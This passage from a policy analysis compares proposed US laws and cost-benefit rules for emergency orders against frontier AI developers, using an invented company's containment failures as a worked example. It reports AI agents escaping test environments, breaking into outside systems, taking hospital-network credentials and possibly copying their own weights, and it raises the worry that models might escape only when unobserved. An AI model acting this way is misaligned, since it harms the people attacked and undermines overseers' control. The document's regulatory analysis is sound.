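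The maximum civil penalty is $10 million a day for each violation, about 5% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter. A rich company could pay that for months. The threat of prison would matter more, and so would an injunction, which the attorney general could obtain by showing that the company had broken the order or was about to.

### Public or classified criteria

JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that the June executive order directed agencies to assess models through a "classified benchmarking process". There are decent reasons to keep the tests secret. Attackers can learn from a published test of hacking ability which abilities the government fears, and developers can train their models to do badly on it.

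The Atlantic Council would keep some technical details classified but publish the criteria that expose a company to a restriction. These would include the capabilities that lead to a review, the severity at which a bug becomes an emergency, the notice period and the appeal process. A company cannot plan around a standard it has never seen, and a court would struggle to tell whether officials had followed it. Bank and nuclear regulators already publish their standards while keeping many of their findings confidential.

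The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary, before making a full finding, to apply any published method for assessing the risk. This requirement has no effect if the secretary has published no methods, which gives the secretary a reason to delay publishing them. Congress could close this gap by setting a date after which only published methods can support a final order.

### A licence, a register or neither

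The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. As with a nuclear reactor, the company would have to satisfy the regulator before going ahead, so officials would not need to show that harm was imminent. Enforcement would also be simpler, because releasing a model without approval would itself be illegal.

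Some objections to a licence are practical. A fair pass mark is hard to set, and a slow regulator could hold up harmless products for months. Officials could also quietly punish a company by leaving its application unanswered. To cover dangers like the escape at OpenAI, a licence would have to apply to training and internal use as well as release, which would make it slower and more intrusive.

The FRONTIER Act uses a register instead. Before building or running a frontier model, a large developer would have to file its name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and pay a fee. The regulator could not reject a registration on the grounds that the company's safety was poor. The penalty for failing to register would be $10,000 a day, and Anthropic earns that much in about five seconds. The register would still be useful in an emergency, because an official who needed to stop a test would know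 whom to call.

The SAFE AI Act takes a position between the two. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal use and release, and models would have to meet federal safety standards. Of the three leading bills, it comes closest to bank supervision. The other two rely on private verifiers, but ARI doubts that enough of them exist. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do the checks itself until a healthy private market develops, and must always keep the authority to act.

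### A technical agency or a security department

The Kill Switch Act gives the decision to the Department of Homeland Security. A security department has staff on duty at night and classified intelligence about attackers, both of which would help if a model were breaking into power companies. But security agencies also want to use the most capable models. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how a department's interests as a customer can get mixed up with its judgment of a company's safety.

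The Atlantic Council proposes dividing the work among three agencies. CAISI would evaluate models, BIS could restrict a model only if CAISI had issued a written finding, and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency would supply information about threats. This arrangement would have mattered in June because, by Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers thought well of the safeguards on Fable 5. The proposal depends on CAISI growing. In July the Atlantic Council described CAISI as underfunded and without a confirmed director.

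Under this arrangement, companies may also stop voluntarily sharing information with CAISI if they expect it to lead to an order. The Atlantic Council therefore suggests that review thresholds should not depend on what companies volunteer. Mandatory reporting is a better answer for serious incidents, because companies that failed to report them would be breaking the law.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the national laboratories, the defence, intelligence and health agencies, and the standards institute that houses CAISI jointly define hazard levels and the safeguards required at each. The scheme borrows from the categories for nuclear sites and biological laboratories. It would bring more expertise to the standards than CAISI has alone, but a committee that large would be poorly suited to deciding on an order during an attack.

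### Independence from the president

Congress has traditionally protected the members of some regulatory agencies by letting the president dismiss them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, in March 2025 without claiming cause. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered *Trump v. Slaughter*. After that case, anyone drafting an AI law should assume that a president can dismiss the head of a new agency at will. The Court has suggested that the Federal Reserve is different because of its history, which an AI regulator would lack.

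Independence therefore has to come from the procedure. A law could require career technical staff to sign a finding before the government issues a final order, pay for their work from compulsory fees, and make the agency publish any dissent. A president could still replace the agency's head, but could not easily hide that the experts disagreed.

The FRONTIER Act does little of this. The Commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary for AI security and would have to consult that official before making a finding, but would not need the official's agreement. If technical staff thought a model was safe, as they reportedly did in June, the secretary could restrict it anyway. The main protection is the hearing, where the developer would see all the information the secretary relied on, and the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. But the secretary would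 also choose the hearing officer.

### State or federal power

Companies would rather follow one national rule than fifty state ones. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, made the same case for uniform standards in the announcement from Jay Obernolte's office. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating model development. It drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

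The July FRONTIER Act was narrower. It barred new state requirements on transparency, independent audits and incident reporting about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. None of the three leading bills in December overrides stronger state laws. The *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) from Sara Jacobs's office calls one of them, the SAFE AI Act, "a floor – not a ceiling". Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards.

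State laws are a safeguard in case the federal government does nothing or protects a company it likes. They are less suitable for emergency orders, because two states could give conflicting instructions about the same running model, and neither would have access to federal intelligence. A sensible division would let states set stronger safety and reporting rules while one federal official decides on emergency stops. States could have the right to refer a danger to that official and get a written answer within a day.

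### A danger that unfolds within hours

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could issue a provisional order the same day an AI agent started breaking into hospital networks, if the secretary knew about the attack. Developers would have 72 hours to report a loss of control to the Commerce Department and 24 hours to tell the police about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Private verifiers would have up to 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, so under these deadlines the first official report could lawfully have arrived after the attack was over.

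The reporting duty would have been more useful earlier. The bill treats any loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, whereas California's law does so only if someone is injured. If the alert on 27 June counted, OpenAI would have had to report it by 30 June, eleven days before the attack began. However, the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and OpenAI could have argued that its staff still controlled the test. The LessWrong essay adds that requiring developers to report escapes might push them to train models that try to escape only when nobody is watching.

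The Atlantic Council's proposals would need changes to work against the attack on the hospitals. Officials would first have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, so they could not act while harm was only likely. The proposals also cover only public access to a product, not an agent running inside the company. Having to notify the congressional commerce and intelligence committees within 48 hours of the finding would not be an obstacle. A workable version would let an official act on one page of reasons but require the official to send Congress the full finding two days later. The FRONTIER Act is similar but allows three days for the notice.

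In the first hours of an emergency, the Kill Switch Act's duty to keep a working shutdown system is probably more useful than any order. Inspectors would have to test the system with drills, since an untested one can fail as OpenAI's did in September.

### A danger that lasts for years

Some dangers are slow, such as a developer having weak security for years or handing over more and more of its research to AI systems that its staff cannot check. The Atlantic Council proposes that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless officials renew them with new evidence. That is a good rule for a shutdown like the one in June, because it stops the government from keeping a product off the market as a bargaining chip. But weak security can stay unchanged, and officials would then have no new evidence with which to renew the order.

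If Wells Fargo's asset cap had needed renewal every 30 days, the Federal Reserve would have had to renew it 89 times. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day periods would have meant about 30 renewals, and the secretary could rely on the same facts each time. Either way, staff would spend much of their time defending the order instead of checking the repairs. A statute needs an emergency power that expires quickly and, for long-lasting problems, an ordinary cease-and-desist power with a full hearing at the start and no automatic expiry.

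The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in addressing dangers that develop slowly. Under it, CAISI could require developers to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into development, and to keep specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues believe this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Unlike an emergency order, such a limit could apply before anyone had proved that a particular model was dangerous.

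Critics who think emergency powers come too late would still find the bill slow. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, the rules on pace would begin in the second half of 2028. Supporters of the superintelligence ban go further, arguing that some systems should never exist, so that no official has to judge in time whether one is out of control. Their argument is strongest for dangers that nobody can reverse. But the ban relies on a list of forbidden traits, and an inaccurate list could prohibit harmless future systems or miss dangerous ones.

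### Political abuse and lost competitiveness

People who fear political abuse can cite the two courts' disagreement over the Pentagon's motives as new evidence. A statute can reduce the risk of abuse by limiting officials to one legal route. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official used another route to impose a restriction on that ground.

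This clause would probably have prevented the June letter if the jailbreak was the real reason for it. But an official could still use export law by citing another reason, such as Chinese access. The clause would not have applied to the Pentagon's designation, which rested on supply-chain grounds. It also has a drawback for safety, because officials could not turn to other laws where the new one proved too narrow. If Congress wants one exclusive power, it therefore has to make that power broad enough to cover those cases. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, raised a related worry that a draft Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers arguably made blocking a dangerous model harder than it is today.

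The other fear is that American companies will fall behind while their rivals, especially in China, carry on. A suspended developer loses sales and perhaps staff, and its customers may switch to a foreign model that anyone can download. Obernolte's office presents the FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds as a way to spare smaller innovators. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a private verifier. But the emergency power applies to frontier developers of any size.

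The evidence from June suggests that a short order does limited commercial damage. Anthropic held a record share sale five months after withdrawing its newest models. A year-long suspension could do far more harm, as could constant uncertainty about which models the government will allow. Published criteria and firm deadlines would therefore help companies as well as the regulator. They would not satisfy people who think any pause could lose a race with China, but that argument would rule out stopping even a developer whose agents were attacking hospitals.

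## Choosing the measure and deciding when to lift it

An official with the legal power to act still has to decide which order to give, whether to give it before a hearing, and when to end it. This section compares these choices using an invented company, Lindmoor, which trains frontier models. Its revenue is $20 million a day, about a ninth of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and its profit is $3 million a day. It supplies 6,000 software firms and 400 hospitals, which use its model to summarise records and draft letters to patients.

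Every figure about Lindmoor's business, its customers and the danger it poses is invented. Its regulator is also invented, and has powers like those of a bank regulator but can use them to protect people outside the company.

### Two containment failures

On day 1, an agent in a training run reaches Lindmoor's payroll server, which is off limits. The company reports this within 24 hours. Lindmoor is now at the warning level of the trial ladder for AI developers, so it preserves its logs and has 14 days to explain the cause. It blames a badly configured firewall and repairs it.

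On day 19, agents in the same run find a password for the network that Lindmoor's engineers use to connect to hospitals. This second failure moves the company to the restriction level, where it must stop that type of test within 24 hours. Its managers change the password but keep the run going, arguing that the rule covers tests and that this run is training.

The regulator needs 30 days to hold a hearing and reach a decision. Its engineers estimate a 10% chance that agents will break into hospital systems in that time and do $3 billion of harm. That sum includes deaths and injuries, which the engineers convert into money as US agencies do when they assess new regulations. The expected harm over the 30 days is therefore $300 million, or $10 million a day if the risk is the same every day.

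### Four possible orders

The table compares four orders the regulator could give on day 20. All the figures are invented, and the harm prevented is counted only from when the order takes effect.

| Order | Share of the danger removed | Harm prevented per day | Cost per day | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training that gives agents tools and a network connection | 80% | $8 million | $1 million | 2 hours |
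| Cap the computing used in any training run | 10% | $1 million | $0.5 million | 14 days |
| Remove the head of research, who kept the run going | 20% | $2 million | $0.2 million | 30 days |
| Halt everything, including service to customers | 95% | $9.5 million | $40 million | 1 day |

The narrow order leaves some danger because agents that Lindmoor uses for other work could also escape. It also leaves chips idle and delays the release of the company's next model. The cap does little at first because the current run is still smaller than Lindmoor's largest one, and inspectors need two weeks to check the company's usage records. A suspension could get the head of research out of the building the same day, but a successor would probably need a month to change how the team works.

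The cost of a full halt falls mainly on customers. They lose a service worth $45 million a day to them, while Lindmoor saves $5 million a day on electricity and rented computers, so the net loss is $40 million a day. The company's lost revenue is not a further cost, because its customers keep that money.

Over 30 days, the narrow order prevents about $240 million of expected harm and costs $30 million. The full halt prevents about $276 million and costs $1.16 billion. An official who looked only at the harm prevented would choose the halt and pay an extra $39 million a day to prevent an extra $1.5 million of harm a day. The cap prevents $16 million of harm and costs $8 million, and removal prevents nothing within the 30 days.

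The narrow order is therefore the best choice here, provided inspectors can check whether Lindmoor obeys it. If the company had falsified its logs, the order might remove only 30% of the danger. The regulator would then do better to halt all training and internal agents while leaving the hospitals connected. The cap and the removal are more useful later, for instance if the head of research defies the order.

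### When to act before a hearing

An official should act before a hearing if

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the danger becomes real during the delay, *H* is the harm that the order would then avoid, and *C* is the cost of stopping for the same period.

For the narrow order, *p* is 10% and *H* is 80% of $3 billion, or $2.4 billion, so the expected harm avoided is $240 million. The order costs $1 million a day for 30 days, or $30 million, so the regulator should act immediately. This holds even if its engineers have overestimated the danger several times over, because the order breaks even at a *p* of 1.25%. The full halt fails the test because it would avoid $285 million of expected harm at a cost of up to $1.2 billion.

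Now suppose the engineers put the chance of a break-in at 1%. The expected harm avoided falls to $24 million, less than the $30 million cost, so the regulator should not stop the run before the hearing. Holding the hearing sooner would not change this result, since a shorter wait reduces the risk and the cost in the same proportion. A cheaper measure might still be justified. If Lindmoor could halve the danger by having staff watch the run day and night, at $200,000 a day, the order would avoid $15 million of expected harm for $6 million.

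The answer changes again when the harm is irreversible. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that a model copies its weights to computers nobody can find, eventually causing $500 billion in damage. The narrow order would avoid 80% of that damage, so the expected harm avoided is $400 million. The regulator should act, and even a chance of about one in 13,000 would be enough to justify the order.

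The formula understates the case for acting because it gives a permanent loss the same weight as a recoverable loss of the same size. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when better information is expected, it is worth accepting some loss to avoid an irreversible step. Here the irreversible step is letting the weights escape, since Lindmoor can restart a training run after a mistaken order.

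### Where the calculation breaks down

Nobody can measure *p* well, and an honest engineer might estimate it at 1% or 10% for the same run. In Lindmoor's case, that difference decides the answer. The company also supplies most of the information about costs and has an incentive to exaggerate them. The regulator should publish a range for each figure and say which figure would change its decision.

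The formula does not limit officials if the possible harm is large enough. If one chance in 13,000 justifies an order, an official could justify an order against almost any frontier developer at almost any time. Anthropic raised a similar objection in June 2026, when it argued that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, would essentially halt all new model deployments. The law should therefore require evidence of a specific failure, such as either of Lindmoor's two, before the regulator applies the formula.

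The formula also leaves out the effect on other companies. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward's *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005) found that one additional fine for water pollution at an American pulp or paper mill cut violations across the state by about two thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills took the regulator more seriously. There are far fewer frontier developers than paper mills, but each would notice an order against Lindmoor. This deterrent effect is a reason to act, although most of the side effects below are reasons for restraint.

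### Customers who depend on one model

The June order gives some evidence of how customers are affected. Spencer Fane notes that the government imposed and lifted the controls without notifying the businesses that relied on the models. A music start-up founder compared losing Fable 5 to losing a drug, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. Hamilton Mann of the Artificial Integrity Institute, quoted in 蕃新聞's *美國禁令引 Anthropic 模型停用潮 企業憂 AI 依賴恐中斷* (2026), thought executives were uneasy because a company knows in advance what ordinary export controls will deny it, whereas this one took away something already built into its work.

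Switching to another model is not always a solution. Gartner, a research firm, advised customers not to rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to its older models. It told them to choose approved substitutes and to pause any work that could not tolerate lower quality or different safety behaviour. Gartner's rival Forrester blamed customers for using a single supplier. Its *Total Recall* recommends testing substitutes before they are needed and keeping an inventory of every process that names a particular model.

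A full halt would probably do more damage than the June suspension did. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models kept running. *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, by the payments company Ramp, found that even after Fable 5 returned, it accounted for only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's business customers bought from Anthropic in a month. A halt would do much more harm to a hospital that has used Lindmoor's model for two years and no longer employs the people who used to write its letters. A regulator could require developers to keep a list of such customers and a tested substitute for each, so that those customers could at least get through a halt.

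### Rivals

Many people predicted in June that the order would help China. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, had just released GLM-5.2, a strong model that anyone can download, and *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) described an opportunity for it. The cybersecurity specialists who protested against the order made the same point, according to *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026). *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reported that European and Canadian leaders worried that the US government could cut off their access without warning.

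One statistic seems to support them, but most of the change it measures came before the order could have had any effect. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* puts Chinese models ahead for 30 weeks in a row up to 22 November, so they took the lead around the start of May, about six weeks before the order of 12 June. OpenRouter's users are also not typical, because they choose it for making switching easy.

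Spending data suggest the setback was short. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (Hammond, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered. Its annualised revenue was $65 billion in July, up from $47 billion in May. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, based on card payments, shows Anthropic retaking the lead from OpenAI that month. Ramp found that 43.5% of businesses paid for Anthropic's products in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June, and that first-time buyers were still choosing American developers. The heaviest spenders were buying more open-source models, but price explains that at least as well as politics. The analysts and investors in Hammond's article likewise thought that, by August, price and performance mattered more than political uncertainty.

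Forecasts made during the order were more pessimistic than the outcome. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its share sale by May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. Anthropic priced it in November 2026. Its 22% chance of a later sale was not unreasonable, but a regulator should treat cost figures from the first week of an order with caution.

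Intervention also does less visible harm by making developers fear a repeat. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that similar measures could return and significantly harm its reputation whatever the outcome, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model, for fear of losing billions in the same way. Some hesitation is desirable if the model is dangerous, but it is wasteful if the company cannot tell what the government objects to.

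### Staff and weights abroad

There is much less evidence about companies moving abroad. The June order is a poor test, since it lasted nineteen days and barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to the models. Longer restrictions on software have moved work overseas before. In 1999 the American security company RSA opened an Australian subsidiary to sell strong encryption that US rules kept it from exporting.

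A frontier developer would find this harder than RSA did, because it needs enormous data centres as well as programmers. But its weights are easier to move, because they fit on a few hard drives. An order against Lindmoor should therefore forbid the company from continuing the run anywhere else and make it log every copy of the weights. Researchers are free to leave, and some might join a less careful rival. A narrow order that ends in a few months gives them less reason to leave than a cap that lasts for years.

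### What companies tell the regulator

Lindmoor's managers reported both failures themselves. If the regulator punishes them for reporting, the next company may look less carefully for failures or describe them more vaguely. A similar worry about outside researchers arose in June, because the jailbreak that Amazon's staff reported had led to a worldwide shutdown.

Other industries have reduced this problem by separating the repair from the punishment. NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from American pilots since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot files a report within ten days, though it can still require a repair or more training. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that companies that reported their own breaches of environmental law later complied better, and that regulators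 inspected them less often.

Companies that volunteer reports may already be more careful, so the finding does not prove that leniency caused the improvement. But it suggests that the regulator can stop Lindmoor's run without fining the company for the failures it disclosed. The regulator could still fine Lindmoor for ignoring the restriction on day 20.

### Lifting Lindmoor's order

The regulator issues the narrow order on day 20 and upholds it after the hearing on day 50. The order has to state the condition for ending it, such as that for 14 days, testers using Lindmoor's own strongest agents fail to reach any machine outside the training run. "Improve safety culture" would be a bad condition, because Lindmoor could not know when it had done enough.

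The regulator chooses the testers and pays them out of compulsory fees. Lindmoor finishes its repair on day 45. On day 52 a test agent escapes through a log server that nobody had thought to check. The company closes the gap, and a second test runs from day 59 to day 72 without an escape. The engineers now put the chance of a break-in at 0.5% over 30 days. Continuing the order would cost $30 million and avoid $12 million of expected harm, so under the formula used to justify the order, it should now end.

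Lindmoor restarts in stages, as Peach Bottom's reactors did. It runs a tenth of its agents for 14 days, then half for another 14, and the order ends on day 101. A staged return limits the damage if the testers have missed something. A product on sale can return to one group of customers at a time, as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did. The order has cost about $73 million in total, less than four days of Lindmoor's revenue.

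The order also specifies what would reinstate it. For 180 days, if any agent reaches a machine outside its run, Lindmoor must stop that type of training within 24 hours and gets a hearing within ten days. Any other problem needs a new case. Lutnick's letter of 30 June had no such rule, and Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Fable and Mythos are back* that the government had still not created transparent rules for future releases. A company in that position has to guess which changes to its models might be risky for its business.

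### Orders that end badly

If the regulator had believed Lindmoor's engineers on day 45 and ended the order without a test, that would have saved $28 million by day 73. But with the log server still open, the chance of a break-in might have been 5% over 30 days, which makes the expected harm about $112 million. OpenAI made this mistake in July 2026, when it restarted its cybersecurity tests four days before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

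If the regulator instead kept the order in force after day 101, the order would cost $1 million a day to avoid $400,000 of expected harm. Officials have a personal reason to keep it anyway, since people will blame whoever lifts an order if an accident follows, and few will notice an unnecessary extra month. The cap on Wells Fargo lasted more than seven years, partly because the two sides disagreed about what the order required. The regulator should have to accept or reject the testers' report within ten days and give written reasons for a rejection, and Lindmoor should be able to ask a court to end the order if the regulator misses that deadline.

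An order can also become a bargaining tool, so that its length no longer depends on the danger. If Lindmoor passes its test on day 72, an official could offer to let it restart only if it drops a lawsuit or gives the government cheap access to its models. The company would probably agree, because each day of delay costs it money. A developer that has failed its test could also get an early release by offering something the government wants.

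Anthropic's promises in June about future models show how easily the terms can grow, even when the promises are sensible. The statute should limit the conditions to fixing the problems in the written findings and require the regulator to publish every promise it accepts. If the government wants anything else from Lindmoor, it should have to wait until the order ends and the company is free to refuse.
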